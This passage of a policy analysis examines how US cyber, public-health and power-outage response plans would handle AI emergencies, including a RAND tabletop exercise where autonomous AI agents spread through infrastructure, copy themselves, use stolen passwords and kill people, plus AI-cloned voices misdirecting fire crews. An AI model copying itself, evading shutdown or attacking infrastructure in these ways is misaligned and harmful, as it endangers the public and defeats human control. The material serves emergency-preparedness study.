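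That argument is mostly persuasive about definitions, but the plan still leaves out some of the work an AI incident requires. Under the cyber plan, the FBI looks for a culprit, CISA looks for network weaknesses, and intelligence analysts look for an adversary. In the chatbot case, the urgent questions are what else the model gets wrong, which other products use it, and whether the previous version is safe to restore. A coordination group could invite people who can answer them, but the plan doesn't require any agency to have such people ready.

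### What the government has added for AI

CISA took an early step in January 2025 with its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which drew on two exercises with companies the year before. The playbook explains how AI developers, their customers and the government can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and what CISA will do with that information. Because it concerns the security of AI systems, it would help with the tampered chatbot much more than with the badly trained one.

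President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further, at least on paper. It called for planning so that, if AI systems fail, the damage to critical services is small, which is broader than protection from hackers. It recommended three things:

- The Commerce Department's AI center should work with industry so that the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams cover AI.
- CISA should revise the playbooks that federal agencies follow in cyber incidents to take account of AI systems, and have agencies' security chiefs consult their AI officers and the Commerce Department.
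- The government should encourage responsible sharing of information about vulnerabilities in AI.

These recommendations were sound, particularly the first, which would give some knowledge of AI models to the teams that go to a hospital or utility after an incident. But the Action Plan set no deadlines for carrying them out.

The clearest later progress has been on vulnerabilities. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks them and decides which repairs should come first. If Warner is right about the November outages, deciding the order of repairs is as important as finding the flaws.

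The order also has the NSA's director decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to be "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this provision to create a mandatory license. Officials who had already spent a month with a model would be much better prepared to respond if it later caused an emergency.

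The order names no lead agency for responding to an AI incident, does not revise the cyber plan and does not mention the response teams proposed in the Action Plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. The order's section on crime tells the Attorney General to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. This covers a criminal who sends out AI agents, but not a case where the agents act without anyone having sent them.

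### The cryptography warning of December 2026

The first real test of early warning involved cryptography, which scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. It protects bank transfers, passwords and most web traffic. On December 5, 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models.

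The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different principles and are designed to resist future quantum computers. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

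The event arguably falls under Directive 41 even though no one had been hurt, because a vulnerability that an adversary could exploit "may" count as a cyber incident. It is less clear whether the incident was significant. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director had jointly assessed that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That assessment would also have made it hard for the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare a significant incident under the 2021 law, because harm was not imminent.

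The companies probably had no duty to report what they had found, because the cyber reporting provisions of the U.S. Code exclude events that threaten a system but have not yet harmed it. That makes their decision to report more creditable, but voluntary reporting is a weak basis for a national warning system. Both companies had strong reasons to cooperate, because they use the same cryptography as everyone else and the flaw was not in their products. A developer that discovered a danger in its own model a week before a profitable launch would face a much harder choice.

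Public communication went badly at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on Monday, November 30, Anthropic announced that its models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which independent cryptographers thought impractical. On Wednesday the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for a faster move to the same family of encryption standards, and eight technology companies backed the call. The joint assessment that there was no immediate and widespread threat came out the same day.

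The two discoveries were unrelated, but an ordinary reader could easily have concluded that AI had broken the new standards, that the government wanted everyone to adopt them at once, and that there was nothing to worry about. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA had aimed its call to "immediately accelerate" at the owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive classified and military networks, not at everyone. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, cybersecurity stocks rose sharply, and even experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

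Saturday's joint statement, which the White House circulated with one from Jay Clayton, was an attempt to repair this. "Bank accounts are not being drained. People don't need to hoard food," an official told Caputo and colleagues. It would have been better to agree on that message before Wednesday.

Directive 41 would not have helped much. Its "Unified Public Communications" section requires only a fact sheet on how to contact the relevant agencies about a cyber incident. The National Response Framework is more useful here because its Emergency Support Function #15 coordinates what the government tells the public. Officials could have used its methods without a formal declaration.

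The muddle arose from a dilemma, because a detailed warning might have led adversaries to the weaknesses, but a vague one left investors and the public to guess. The companies and the government specified the remedy but kept the mathematics vague. That seems right, since owners can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones.

The repair resembles Y2K. Every owner has to find and replace old code, the government can mostly only persuade them to do it, and some people will think the alarm was false if nothing goes wrong. But Y2K had a fixed deadline, whereas nobody knows when someone less scrupulous will make the same discovery. Trump had already signed an order in June to speed up the change. On December 10, a House Homeland Security subcommittee is scheduled to hold *Not If, But When*, a hearing on encryption and the country's readiness for a major AI incident.

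## Pandemic and power-outage plans applied to AI

The federal cyber plan would probably not cover a medical chatbot whose bad advice killed patients, because nobody would have broken into a computer. An AI emergency might fit better under public health plans, which deal with dangers that spread from host to host, or infrastructure plans, which deal with the loss of a service that nearly everyone uses.

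### The Biological Incident Annex

FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) covers serious outbreaks of human disease, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the public health and medical response. After a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA shares the lead with HHS. If someone may have released the pathogen on purpose, the FBI leads a criminal investigation at the same time.

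A pathogen made with an AI model's help would not need a new plan, because the annex already warns planners about engineered pathogens that can evade immunity, and doctors would treat patients the same way whoever or whatever designed the germ. The FBI could also look for evidence in the AI company's records of what the user had asked.

States and localities hold most of the legal power over outbreaks. An assistant secretary at HHS decides when an outbreak needs several federal departments, and the annex lists signs to look for, such as the health department using up its own resources or similar illnesses appearing at once in places far apart. The second sign would be just as useful for AI. If hospitals in Maine and Arizona reported the same strange failure on the same morning, officials should suspect a shared cause.

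ESF #8, led by HHS, supplies medical help and would work normally if an AI failure injured people or disabled hospitals. But its capacity is limited. Private organizations provide most American healthcare, and according to the annex, the federal government "does not have sufficient resources to replace this private sector capability."

### What the health secretary can declare

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the health secretary declare a public health emergency without a governor's request. The secretary must find either that a disease or disorder presents such an emergency or that a public health emergency "otherwise exists". Secretaries have declared emergencies for hurricanes and the opioid crisis as well as for epidemics, so a wave of overdoses caused by chatbots could qualify even though the biological annex would not apply.

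The declaration lets the secretary relax certain legal requirements, spend any money available in an emergency fund, and allow states to temporarily reassign staff paid through federal health programs. If the President has also declared an emergency, the secretary can waive some Medicare, Medicaid and health privacy rules. A hospital that had lost its AI record-keeping system might need such waivers. But the declaration would not let the secretary order a company to withdraw a chatbot.

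The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, might be able to remove a faulty AI product from use. It can order a company to stop distributing a medical device, and then to recall it, if the device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. Software can be a medical device. This is probably the clearest federal power to do this, but whether it applies depends on what the product is for. It is much more likely to cover a program sold to calculate heart-drug doses than a general-purpose assistant that people happen to ask about their pills.

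### How FEMA took over the COVID-19 response

HHS led the federal response to COVID-19 at first, with support from other agencies. Secretary Alex Azar declared a public health emergency on January 31, 2020, and President Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act on March 13. Less than a week later, the White House put FEMA in charge of coordinating federal operations. Senior officials from FEMA and HHS then ran the response through a Unified Coordination Group, while a White House task force under Vice President Mike Pence handled policy.

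In January, officials most needed to understand a new virus, which was work for HHS scientists. By mid-March, every state wanted masks, gowns and ventilators at once, and FEMA had the regional offices, contracts and Disaster Relief Fund to help supply them. HHS kept its doctors and legal powers. The handover to FEMA made sense, but it came two months into the emergency, so states had to learn a new way to request help when both agencies were already overloaded.

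FEMA's 2023 annex is meant to avoid a repeat. If a large outbreak begins with little warning and the President makes a declaration, FEMA is to immediately open its national coordination center and share the lead with the responsible agencies. According to a note in the annex, FEMA may also have to lead the response to a complex biological incident without a Stafford declaration.

An AI response could divide the work the same way only if FEMA had a specialist agency to share the lead with. In 2020, HHS had scientists who studied the virus, laboratories that tested for it, and legal authority to limit its spread, but no federal agency has that combination for AI.

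### Contagion and copying

A model can spread if a person, or the model itself, copies its files to another computer. If the files take up one terabyte and the connection carries a billion bits a second, copying them takes a little over two hours. If every copy made another at that rate, one model would become 1,024 after ten rounds, or about 22 hours. A disease whose cases doubled every three days, roughly the pace of COVID-19 early in the American outbreak, would take a month to grow as much.

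That calculation exaggerates the danger, because a copy does nothing until it runs. Almost anyone can catch a new virus, but few computers have enough of the right chips to run a large model. The copies would quickly run out of suitable computers, and investigators could begin with the data centers able to run them. Many more computers could run smaller models.

An AI agent could also spread its activity without copying the model. It could use stolen passwords to log in to many computers and have each one send requests to the original model over the internet. The developer could stop all of this activity by cutting off access to the model, whereas health officials have no equivalent way to stop a virus.

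Some public health methods also suit AI incidents. Epidemiologists watch for unusual clusters of symptoms before any laboratory has identified the disease, and network engineers can watch for unusual traffic or a sudden rise in identical errors. FEMA cautions in its annex that the first cases found may be far from where an outbreak began, and that many people may already be infected by then. Both warnings would apply to AI agents moving between networks.

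Isolation is comparable to unplugging an infected machine. Public advice also has a parallel. The annex calls for early, consistent messages, partly because frightened people who have not been exposed can fill hospitals. In an AI emergency, anxious managers might shut down working systems that patients needed. Officials would have to tell them which products were affected and which were safe to leave on.

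The pandemic comparison is less useful when officials need to prove who or what caused an incident. A laboratory can identify many pathogens within hours, and another laboratory can repeat the test. No equally reliable test can show which AI model broke into a network, or whether a human did. The same model can behave differently under different instructions, and several models can produce similar code. Investigators might find the answer in a provider's logs, but only if the agent used that provider and the provider kept the logs.

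Quarantine powers also fit AI incidents poorly. Federal law authorizes the health secretary to act to prevent communicable disease from spreading into the country and between states, and states have their own powers to confine people who are infected or may have been exposed. These laws apply to people, so a health officer could not use them to disconnect a server. The nearest equivalent covers only federal civilian agencies, which CISA ordered to disconnect the compromised software during the SolarWinds hack in December 2020. CISA could only advise private companies to do the same.

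Public health also has its own workforce. City, county and state health departments employ people who trace cases and interview patients every week, so a pandemic requires them to do more of what they already know how to do. Few local governments employ anyone who investigates AI failures.

### The Power Outage Incident Annex

If an AI system blacked out several states, responders would use FEMA's *Power Outage Incident Annex* (2025), which covers outages that last more than 72 hours and leave millions of people without electricity. The annex is deliberately "source agnostic", meaning its instructions for helping people are the same whether a storm, an accident or a hacker caused the outage.

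Utility companies restore the power and control their own repairs, with support from the Department of Energy through ESF #12, while FEMA coordinates shelter, food, medical help and evacuation. According to the annex, dialysis centers generally have no backup generators, and the failure rate of generators rises to about 15% after 24 hours of continuous use. At that rate, a city relying on twenty generators could expect about three to fail. All of this would still apply if the blackout had started in an AI program.

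The annex is weaker on the length of the outage. FEMA plans to send its limited resources first to areas that should regain power within two weeks, because those areas can then take in people from elsewhere. It also plans to send selected help to crowded areas facing the longest outages and to people who cannot leave. This plan depends on a reasonable forecast of when power will return. A utility can estimate how long replacing a transformer will take, but it may have little idea how long it will take to find out why a control program keeps tripping the lines.

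An AI agent that still had access to the control network could also undo the repairs. The annex covers a similar case by adding the cyber plan's coordinating groups when a significant cyber incident caused the outage. Those groups would need to tell FEMA whether the power was likely to stay on. The Department of Energy (2022) notes that agencies may waive some safety and security rules to speed up restoration. The groups would also need to be careful with these waivers, which would be risky if the agent still had access.

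Plans for power outages apply up to a point to the loss of an AI service. The provider would make repairs while FEMA looked after everyone else, and ESF #14, under CISA, could help hospitals, banks and water companies find out which of them depended on the failed provider. But replacing the service would be harder than replacing grid power. A hospital can run on a diesel generator because electricity is the same whoever generates it, whereas if it switched to another company's model, it would have to check that the model gave safe answers and might have to rewrite the software around it.

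Electric companies also routinely help one another, which AI companies do not. More than 2,000 public utilities and rural cooperatives have signed a single mutual aid agreement, and many companies share spare transformers. An AI developer could perhaps borrow computing capacity from a competitor, but it would be reluctant to hand over its model. After a blackout, everyone wants service restored, but restarting a faulty AI model might restart the harm.

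Funding would be a problem in both cases. FEMA normally gives no Stafford Act aid to businesses, including the for-profit utilities that serve more than two-thirds of the population. Public and cooperative utilities can receive it.

### Whether AI belongs to an infrastructure sector

When diesel is scarce, officials have to decide which critical infrastructure gets fuel first, so whether a data center counts as critical infrastructure could affect how soon it gets fuel. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system of 16 sectors, such as energy, water and healthcare. Each has a responsible federal agency, and CISA coordinates them all. A White House memorandum (2024)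 governs the system and calls for risk assessments that consider how failures in one sector could spread to others.

AI and data centers are not among the 16 sectors, but they can fall within existing ones. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee that data centers were "rapidly expanding and evolving components of the communications and information technology sectors". CISA is responsible for both sectors, so it is the most natural agency to call first when an AI service fails.

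Others find this too vague. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) argues that, without a separate designation for data centers, no agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on them. Representative Andy Ogles complained at the House hearing that the framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Britain already treats data centers as a separate sector, and MeriTalk reported that every witness agreed, when asked, that Congress should do the same.

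Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) goes further and asks the President to make AI a sector, including models, chips and data centers. The advocacy group relies on four tests that CISA proposed in 2021:

- the assets provide common functions to society, the economy or government
- losing them would be debilitating
- existing arrangements do not manage the risk adequately
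- the industry would benefit from the coordination that a sector receives

The case on the second test is getting stronger. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees, and 51% of state and local ones, used AI at least several times a week, though the survey does not show whether they would be unable to work without it. The first test is awkward for such a broad sector, because a chip factory and a chatbot company have different emergencies.

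Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, expects departments to fight over who would lead an AI sector. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, he describes similar trouble over space systems, where "everyone in the government has to agree" on the owner. Hayden says a new program called ANCHOR-CI offers a quicker route, because it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors and call urgent meetings with them.

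That program would replace a legal framework, ended by the Department of Homeland Security in March 2025, that let companies and officials discuss infrastructure risks in confidence. *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (Geller, 2026) reports that the department proposed the replacement only in July 2026, after a backlash from experts and infrastructure operators. Adding the largest AI companies through ANCHOR-CI seems better than waiting for a new sector, since it would give them a known contact at CISA now. Neither step would let the government shut down a model. The sector system consists mostly of voluntary partnerships, which mainly provide advice, warnings and technical services.

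### The grid security emergency

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, lets the Secretary of Energy issue binding emergency orders to the electricity sector. Once the President declares a "grid security emergency" in writing, the Secretary can order the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure to take measures to protect or restore it. Each order lasts up to 15 days and is renewable. The Secretary could, for example, order a utility to disconnect a control program and run its substations by hand.

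The definition in the U.S. Code's *Critical electric infrastructure security* covers a limited set of causes. It includes "a malicious act using electronic communication or an electromagnetic pulse" and a geomagnetic storm, which is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage electrical equipment. It also covers physical attacks, as the Energy Department explained when it published a rule in the Federal Register (2018). The President may act when one of these events is an imminent danger, before any power outage occurs.

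An AI malfunction with no malicious actor, such as a utility's own program misreading demand and tripping the lines, would not meet this definition. Congress clearly considered causes without malice, because it included geomagnetic storms, but it named no others. To cover software accidents, a court would have to extend a short and specific list.

A criminal who sent AI agents into a utility's network would plainly qualify. An agent that broke in without instructions from anyone is a harder case. "Malicious" is probably best read as describing the kind of act, such as breaking into a control system and disabling it, much as engineers call code malicious without knowing who wrote it. The other reading, that malice requires a mind that intends harm, would force the President to judge an AI agent's intent during a blackout. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the emergency begins when the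 President gives the Secretary a written determination, and few utilities would refuse an order while they waited for a court to interpret one word.

Section 202(c) of the same law partly fills the gap for accidents. It lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run and utilities to connect their lines during a shortage, whatever the cause and without a presidential declaration. The section does not cover the faulty program, but a utility has every reason to switch that off without an order.

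The gap would matter more if the program belonged to an outside AI company, because section 215A does not cover a company merely because its model is disrupting the grid. The Secretary might be able to order a utility to cut power to the company's data center, but only to protect the electricity system, and the data center could keep running on its own generators until they ran out of fuel. This authority would not apply if the model were harming hospitals but not the grid.

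### Cyber, infrastructure and health plans compared

Officials can use these plans together. If an AI agent disabled a regional grid and corrupted hospital records, the FBI, CISA, the Energy Department, HHS and FEMA would all respond on the same day. Each would have work to do, but the power to stop the agent would depend on whose computers it was using.

| Kind of plan | Trigger | Lead agency | Power to stop the source | Fit with AI |
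|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Harm, or imminent harm, to computers, networks or data | FBI for the threat; CISA for technical help; intelligence director's office for intelligence | Court warrants; CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies | Good for break-ins by AI agents; poor for harmful advice without a breach |
| Infrastructure | A long outage that utilities and states cannot handle; for grid orders, a written presidential determination | Energy Department for power; FEMA for the effects on people | Orders to owners, operators and users of the grid, mainly after an attack | Good for the effects of an AI-caused blackout; poor for the loss of an AI service |
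| Health | An outbreak that needs several federal departments, or a declaration by the health secretary | HHS, joined by FEMA after a Stafford Act declaration; FBI for a suspected attack | Quarantine of people; recall of medical devices | Good for a pathogen made with AI's help; poor for software that copies itself |

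## A simulated attack by uncontrolled AI agents, traced through the framework

In the spring of 2025, RAND, a nonprofit research organization, began asking groups of officials and analysts how they would advise the President during an attack by AI agents that nobody controlled. In the scenario, hacked machines kill people and disrupt water and electricity, so the response would involve the cyber, power and health plans at the same time. The participants talked mostly about strategy and very little about relief, but the scenario is detailed enough to trace through the National Response Framework one function at a time.

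### The "Robot Insurgency" scenario

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the scenario over two months. Each was a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency without moving staff or equipment. It lasted two hours and required no preparation. RAND designed the format for 10 to 16 people, who played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

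The first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026. A huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the equipment that runs water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States. Similar attacks are reported abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. RAND gives no dollar figure for the damage.

The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer-controlled machinery around the world and have begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

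### What the players asked for

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which a President could hardly request while mobilizing against China.

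Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is all-hazards reasoning, though the players don't seem to have used that term.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted that the government could do so selectively, or at all. They didn't know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from Homeland Security's general list of sectors. Some suggested building physical off switches into machines, because a hacked machine might ignore a command sent over a network. In two runs, players worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

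By the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and said the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out.

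### What role-playing can show

An exercise like this is good for learning what officials would ask and what they could not find out. All four groups wanted a way to shut machines down selectively, so the request probably didn't come from one forceful player. But the exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, whether AI agents could carry it out, or whether a selective shutdown would work.

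The design also influenced some of the findings. RAND decided how far the agents had spread before the second turn, which largely determined how hopeless the situation looked. It also withheld the attacker's identity and invited the players to discuss it, so they were bound to spend time on attribution. It is more informative that the players arrived at incompatible policies for different possible culprits.

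The choice of players matters too. Smith and colleagues list 50 participants, of whom 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. One run had eleven officials and no analysts, while another had one official among twelve people. RAND says it invited officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. It does not mention Homeland Security, Energy, or Health and Human Services, which would do much of the relief work.

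The finding that no plan existed is therefore the opinion of people who may never have used FEMA's plan for long power outages or the federal cyber plan. They were right that the government had no detailed plan for stopping the agents, but too pessimistic if they meant it had no plan for a city without power.

The scenario's date has passed without such an attack, but that is weak evidence about the more capable AI systems developers have built since.

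### How the reconstruction works

RAND did not work out which Emergency Support Functions (ESFs) would respond, so the timeline below applies the government's written plans to RAND's scenario. The 26 deaths, the types of machine, the disruptions elsewhere and the discovery a week later come from that scenario. The times, the official decisions and the other details are assumptions.

Suppose the attack begins at 8 a.m. on a Monday. It cuts power to parts of Los Angeles, forces a water plant to switch to manual control, and causes smaller failures in nine other states. Suppose also that FEMA and CISA have as many trained staff as their plans require, which is optimistic.

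### Reconstruction: the first day

Between 8 and 9 a.m., the attack would look like a series of accidents. Driverless cars would crash, drones would fall, and some neighborhoods would lose power. Local fire and police commanders would take charge, and the city's power and water utility would send crews to operate equipment by hand. Commanders of nearby military bases could help immediately. According to FEMA's *Emergency Support Function 15 Standard Operating Procedures* (2025), they may assist for up to three days to save lives and limit property damage, as long as this does not interfere with their own mission.

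By about 10 a.m., several federal agencies would each know part of what had happened. Aviation officials would have reports about drones, and the Department of Energy about substations. FEMA would activate ESF #5, information and planning, to combine these reports. CISA would activate ESF #2, communications, whose duties include working with states and industry to keep a shared picture of cyber and communications problems (Department of Homeland Security, *Emergency Support Function #2*, 2016).

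None of this would have to wait for a declaration. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also activate ESF #12 (energy) at this stage, according to the Department of Energy's *Emergency Support Function (ESF) #12 Frequently Asked Questions*.

Around noon, the agencies would form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. With people dead and power systems under attack, the incident would rate at or near the top of the government's six-level cyber scale. The FBI would lead the search for the attacker, and CISA would lead technical help for the victims.

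Declarations would probably begin that afternoon. California's governor could ask for an emergency declaration, but a request based only on the deaths might fail, as Florida's did after the Pulse shooting. A careful governor would ask for specific things the state lacked, such as generators, drinking water and technicians. The President could also declare a nationwide emergency without a request, arguing that defending the country against such an attack is a federal responsibility. A major disaster declaration would have to wait for evidence that a fire, flood or explosion had caused enough damage.

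By evening, the Secretary of Homeland Security could also declare a significant incident, the President could declare a grid security emergency, and the health secretary could declare a public health emergency. Officials would then have made four declarations under four laws, but none of these declarations would authorize anyone to order a cloud computing company to shut down a data center.

The Stafford Act declaration would also rule out using Directive 44, the 2016 rule on lead agencies, which according to Domestic Preparedness does not apply to Stafford Act incidents. The President could still name someone to lead the response to the AI agents, but without the arrangements that the directive already sets out.

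### What seven support functions would deliver

By Monday evening, seven functions would be active. The table, which is part of the reconstruction, shows what each could deliver in Los Angeles and one question its staff could not answer without knowing more about the attacker.

| ESF | Work on the first day | Unanswered question |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Communications | Radios and temporary networks for responders; technical help for owners of hacked systems | Is the attacker still inside other networks? |
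| 5. Information and planning | A shared account of the damage and a plan for the next day | Do the failures in ten states have one cause? |
| 8. Public health and medical | Extra medical staff and supplies; advice on water safety | Which hospital computers and devices are safe to use? |
| 12. Energy | Damage assessments, technical advice and a forecast of when power will return | Will repaired equipment keep working? |
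| 13. Public safety and security | Officers to guard substations and direct traffic | When may an officer disable a moving vehicle? |
| 14. Cross-sector business and infrastructure | Contact between utilities, vehicle companies, hospitals and suppliers | Which companies should disconnect first? |
| 15. External affairs | One source of public warnings and answers for the press | Which machines should people avoid? |

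Some of this help would be more useful than RAND's players expected. In one run, players warned that the agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not trust their phones. Under ESF #2, the Forest Service and the Department of the Interior can lend the radio systems they use for wildfires, along with engineers and technicians. The radios could connect a command post with hospitals and utility crews, though they would not replace a national phone network.

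Under ESF #14, CISA could begin to answer the players' question about which infrastructure to unplug. It could ask vehicle companies, water utilities and equipment makers which products had failed and who else used them. If three of the ten states reported failures in the same model of pump controller, CISA could warn every owner it could find. The owners would still decide whether to disconnect, and a water company might reasonably hesitate if it had too few people to run its pumps by hand.

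The officers under ESF #13 would not look for the attacker, because *Emergency Support Function #13* (2008) distinguishes their work from criminal investigation and provides help to the FBI during terrorist incidents only if the bureau asks. This division is adequate for guarding a substation but less helpful to an officer facing a hacked delivery truck with a person trapped inside. RAND's players wanted rules of engagement for such unfamiliar threats, and none of the seven functions would supply them.

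The choice of lead agency would also determine who spoke to the public. Under FEMA's procedures, the Department of Homeland Security normally directs ESF #15, but if the President names another lead agency, that agency can appoint its own director. ESF #15 staff would set up a joint information center so that agencies could agree on what to tell people. If the usual networks were unreliable, the military could provide a portable satellite terminal to send video to broadcasters.

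A joint information center delivers instructions, but someone else has to decide what they should be. In two of RAND's runs, players could not agree on what to ask of civilians. Some thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. For the first evening, the sensible advice would be to stay away from driverless vehicles and robots, leave hospital equipment alone, and report anything that moved unexpectedly.

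### Reconstruction: Tuesday to Sunday

The relief effort would probably go fairly well on Tuesday. Trucks would bring water, medical teams would help crowded hospitals, and the Department of Energy's regional coordinator would pass requests between the utility, the state and FEMA. FEMA could reimburse some of the utility's emergency costs because the city owns it.

On Wednesday, the utility restores a substation, but it shuts down again forty minutes later. Its engineers can't tell whether they missed a fault or the attacker still has access, so the Department of Energy has to withdraw its forecast of when power will return. Losing the forecast would immediately affect relief, because under its outage plan, FEMA relies on such forecasts to decide which areas to help first. With a bad forecast, FEMA could send generators to the wrong side of the city.

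The response would stall at this point because no function has the job of finding the agents everywhere, including on the computers of people who have noticed nothing wrong. ESF #2 comes closest of the seven functions to dealing with the source of the attack. The Department of Homeland Security says that its technical help "may include attribution, mitigation, and remediation", so a CISA team could try to identify what had entered the utility's network, limit the damage and remove it, but it would be helping one owner with one network.

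A calculation with invented figures shows why that matters. Suppose the agents occupy 1,000 networks on Wednesday morning, and response teams can clean 100 a day. Each night, the agents spread from the networks they still hold and increase the total by 10%. After the first day and night, the total is (1,000 − 100) × 1.10, or 990. After seven days, the teams have cleaned 700 networks, but about 905 are infected. If the nightly increase is 12%, the total rises to about 1,081 over the same week. Teams could therefore report success at every site while the number of infected networks grows. Nobody running a support function would have the job of measuring the rate of spread.

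The support functions exist mainly to deliver help, so it would be unfair to blame them alone for this. The January 2008 version of FEMA's *Emergency Support Function #2* assigned incidents that were mainly cyber to a separate Cyber Incident Annex and gave ESF #2 only a supporting role in them.

Formally, the job now belongs to the FBI. It could obtain warrants, seize servers and ask cloud companies to close accounts. But during the first week it would probably be looking for a government or a criminal group, as RAND's players were. It would need people who could recognize an AI agent from its behavior, and quick cooperation from the owners of thousands of machines, many of them abroad. The response would stall more because the FBI lacked the people and powers to do this work fast enough than because no agency was in charge.

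Relief and investigation would also begin to conflict. The Unified Coordination Group running the relief effort in Los Angeles would want the substation working by nightfall, but the Cyber Unified Coordination Group in Washington might want it disconnected until investigators had copied its data. The Secretary of Homeland Security could not overrule either group, so if they could not agree, the dispute would go to the Principals Committee at the White House, which would already be arguing about China.

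### Reconstruction: the second Monday

The second turn of RAND's simulation begins when the government learns that AI agents carried out the attack. A nurse, a shelter manager or a line worker would do almost exactly the same job as the day before, so the all-hazards approach would work well for them.

The news would change the search for the source. If the agents used a model hosted on its developer's servers, the developer might end the attack within hours. If they had their own copies of a model, officials would have to find the data centers running those copies, and some would be in countries that did not want American help. By this stage, every group of RAND's players wanted China's cooperation and wished someone had opened a private channel for it in advance.

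Shutting down the agents could also harm more people. Suppose officials decide to isolate a Nevada data center that is running copies of the agents, but twelve hospitals keep their patient records there. HHS would need time to help the hospitals print medication lists or move the records, and the agents could keep spreading in the meantime. An electromagnetic pulse would be a far worse choice in a populated area, because it could disable the hospitals' equipment. Smith and colleagues found that players wanted estimates of such side effects before acting. The staff of ESFs #8, #12 and #14 could supply some of them if the people planning the shutdown asked.

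Players in every run also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. Federal responders can deliver diesel generators and bottled water to Los Angeles, but they do not stock uncorrupted bank records or spare hospital software. Banks and hospitals would have had to make those copies before the attack and keep them disconnected from their networks.

Responders would also have trouble deciding when the emergency was over. A fire chief can inspect a building and confirm that the fire is out, but a month without another attack might mean either that the agents were gone or that some were inactive on computers nobody had checked. FEMA could close its shelters once the power was reliable, but CISA and the FBI might have to continue the search for months.

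### Other exercises with AI

Unlike RAND's exercise, whose players sat at the top of government, a tabletop exercise in Virginia on January 30, 2025 tested the people who answer emergency calls. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a meeting of public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts, held with Fairfax County at its emergency operations building. The participants discussed problems that existing AI tools could cause for first responders.

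One problem was a flood of fake emergency calls. Reddish (2025), in *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response*, asks whether firefighters should respond to a tenth report of a burning building if the previous nine were false. He also describes a cloned voice that orders a fire crew across town, away from its assigned area. He suggests a simple defense against such calls, which is for the crew to call back on a known number before obeying an unusual order. If the agents in RAND's scenario could imitate voices, the same check would help the relief teams in Los Angeles.

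In a survey before the Virginia exercise, 87% of the emergency responders were slightly concerned or not concerned at all about AI disrupting their work. By the end, most participants were significantly more worried and thought disruption could come within six months. The change shows that many responders had not considered the problem, but it is poor evidence of its seriousness. The Center for AI Policy, where Reddish worked, campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, and its event opened with presentations on how fast AI was improving.

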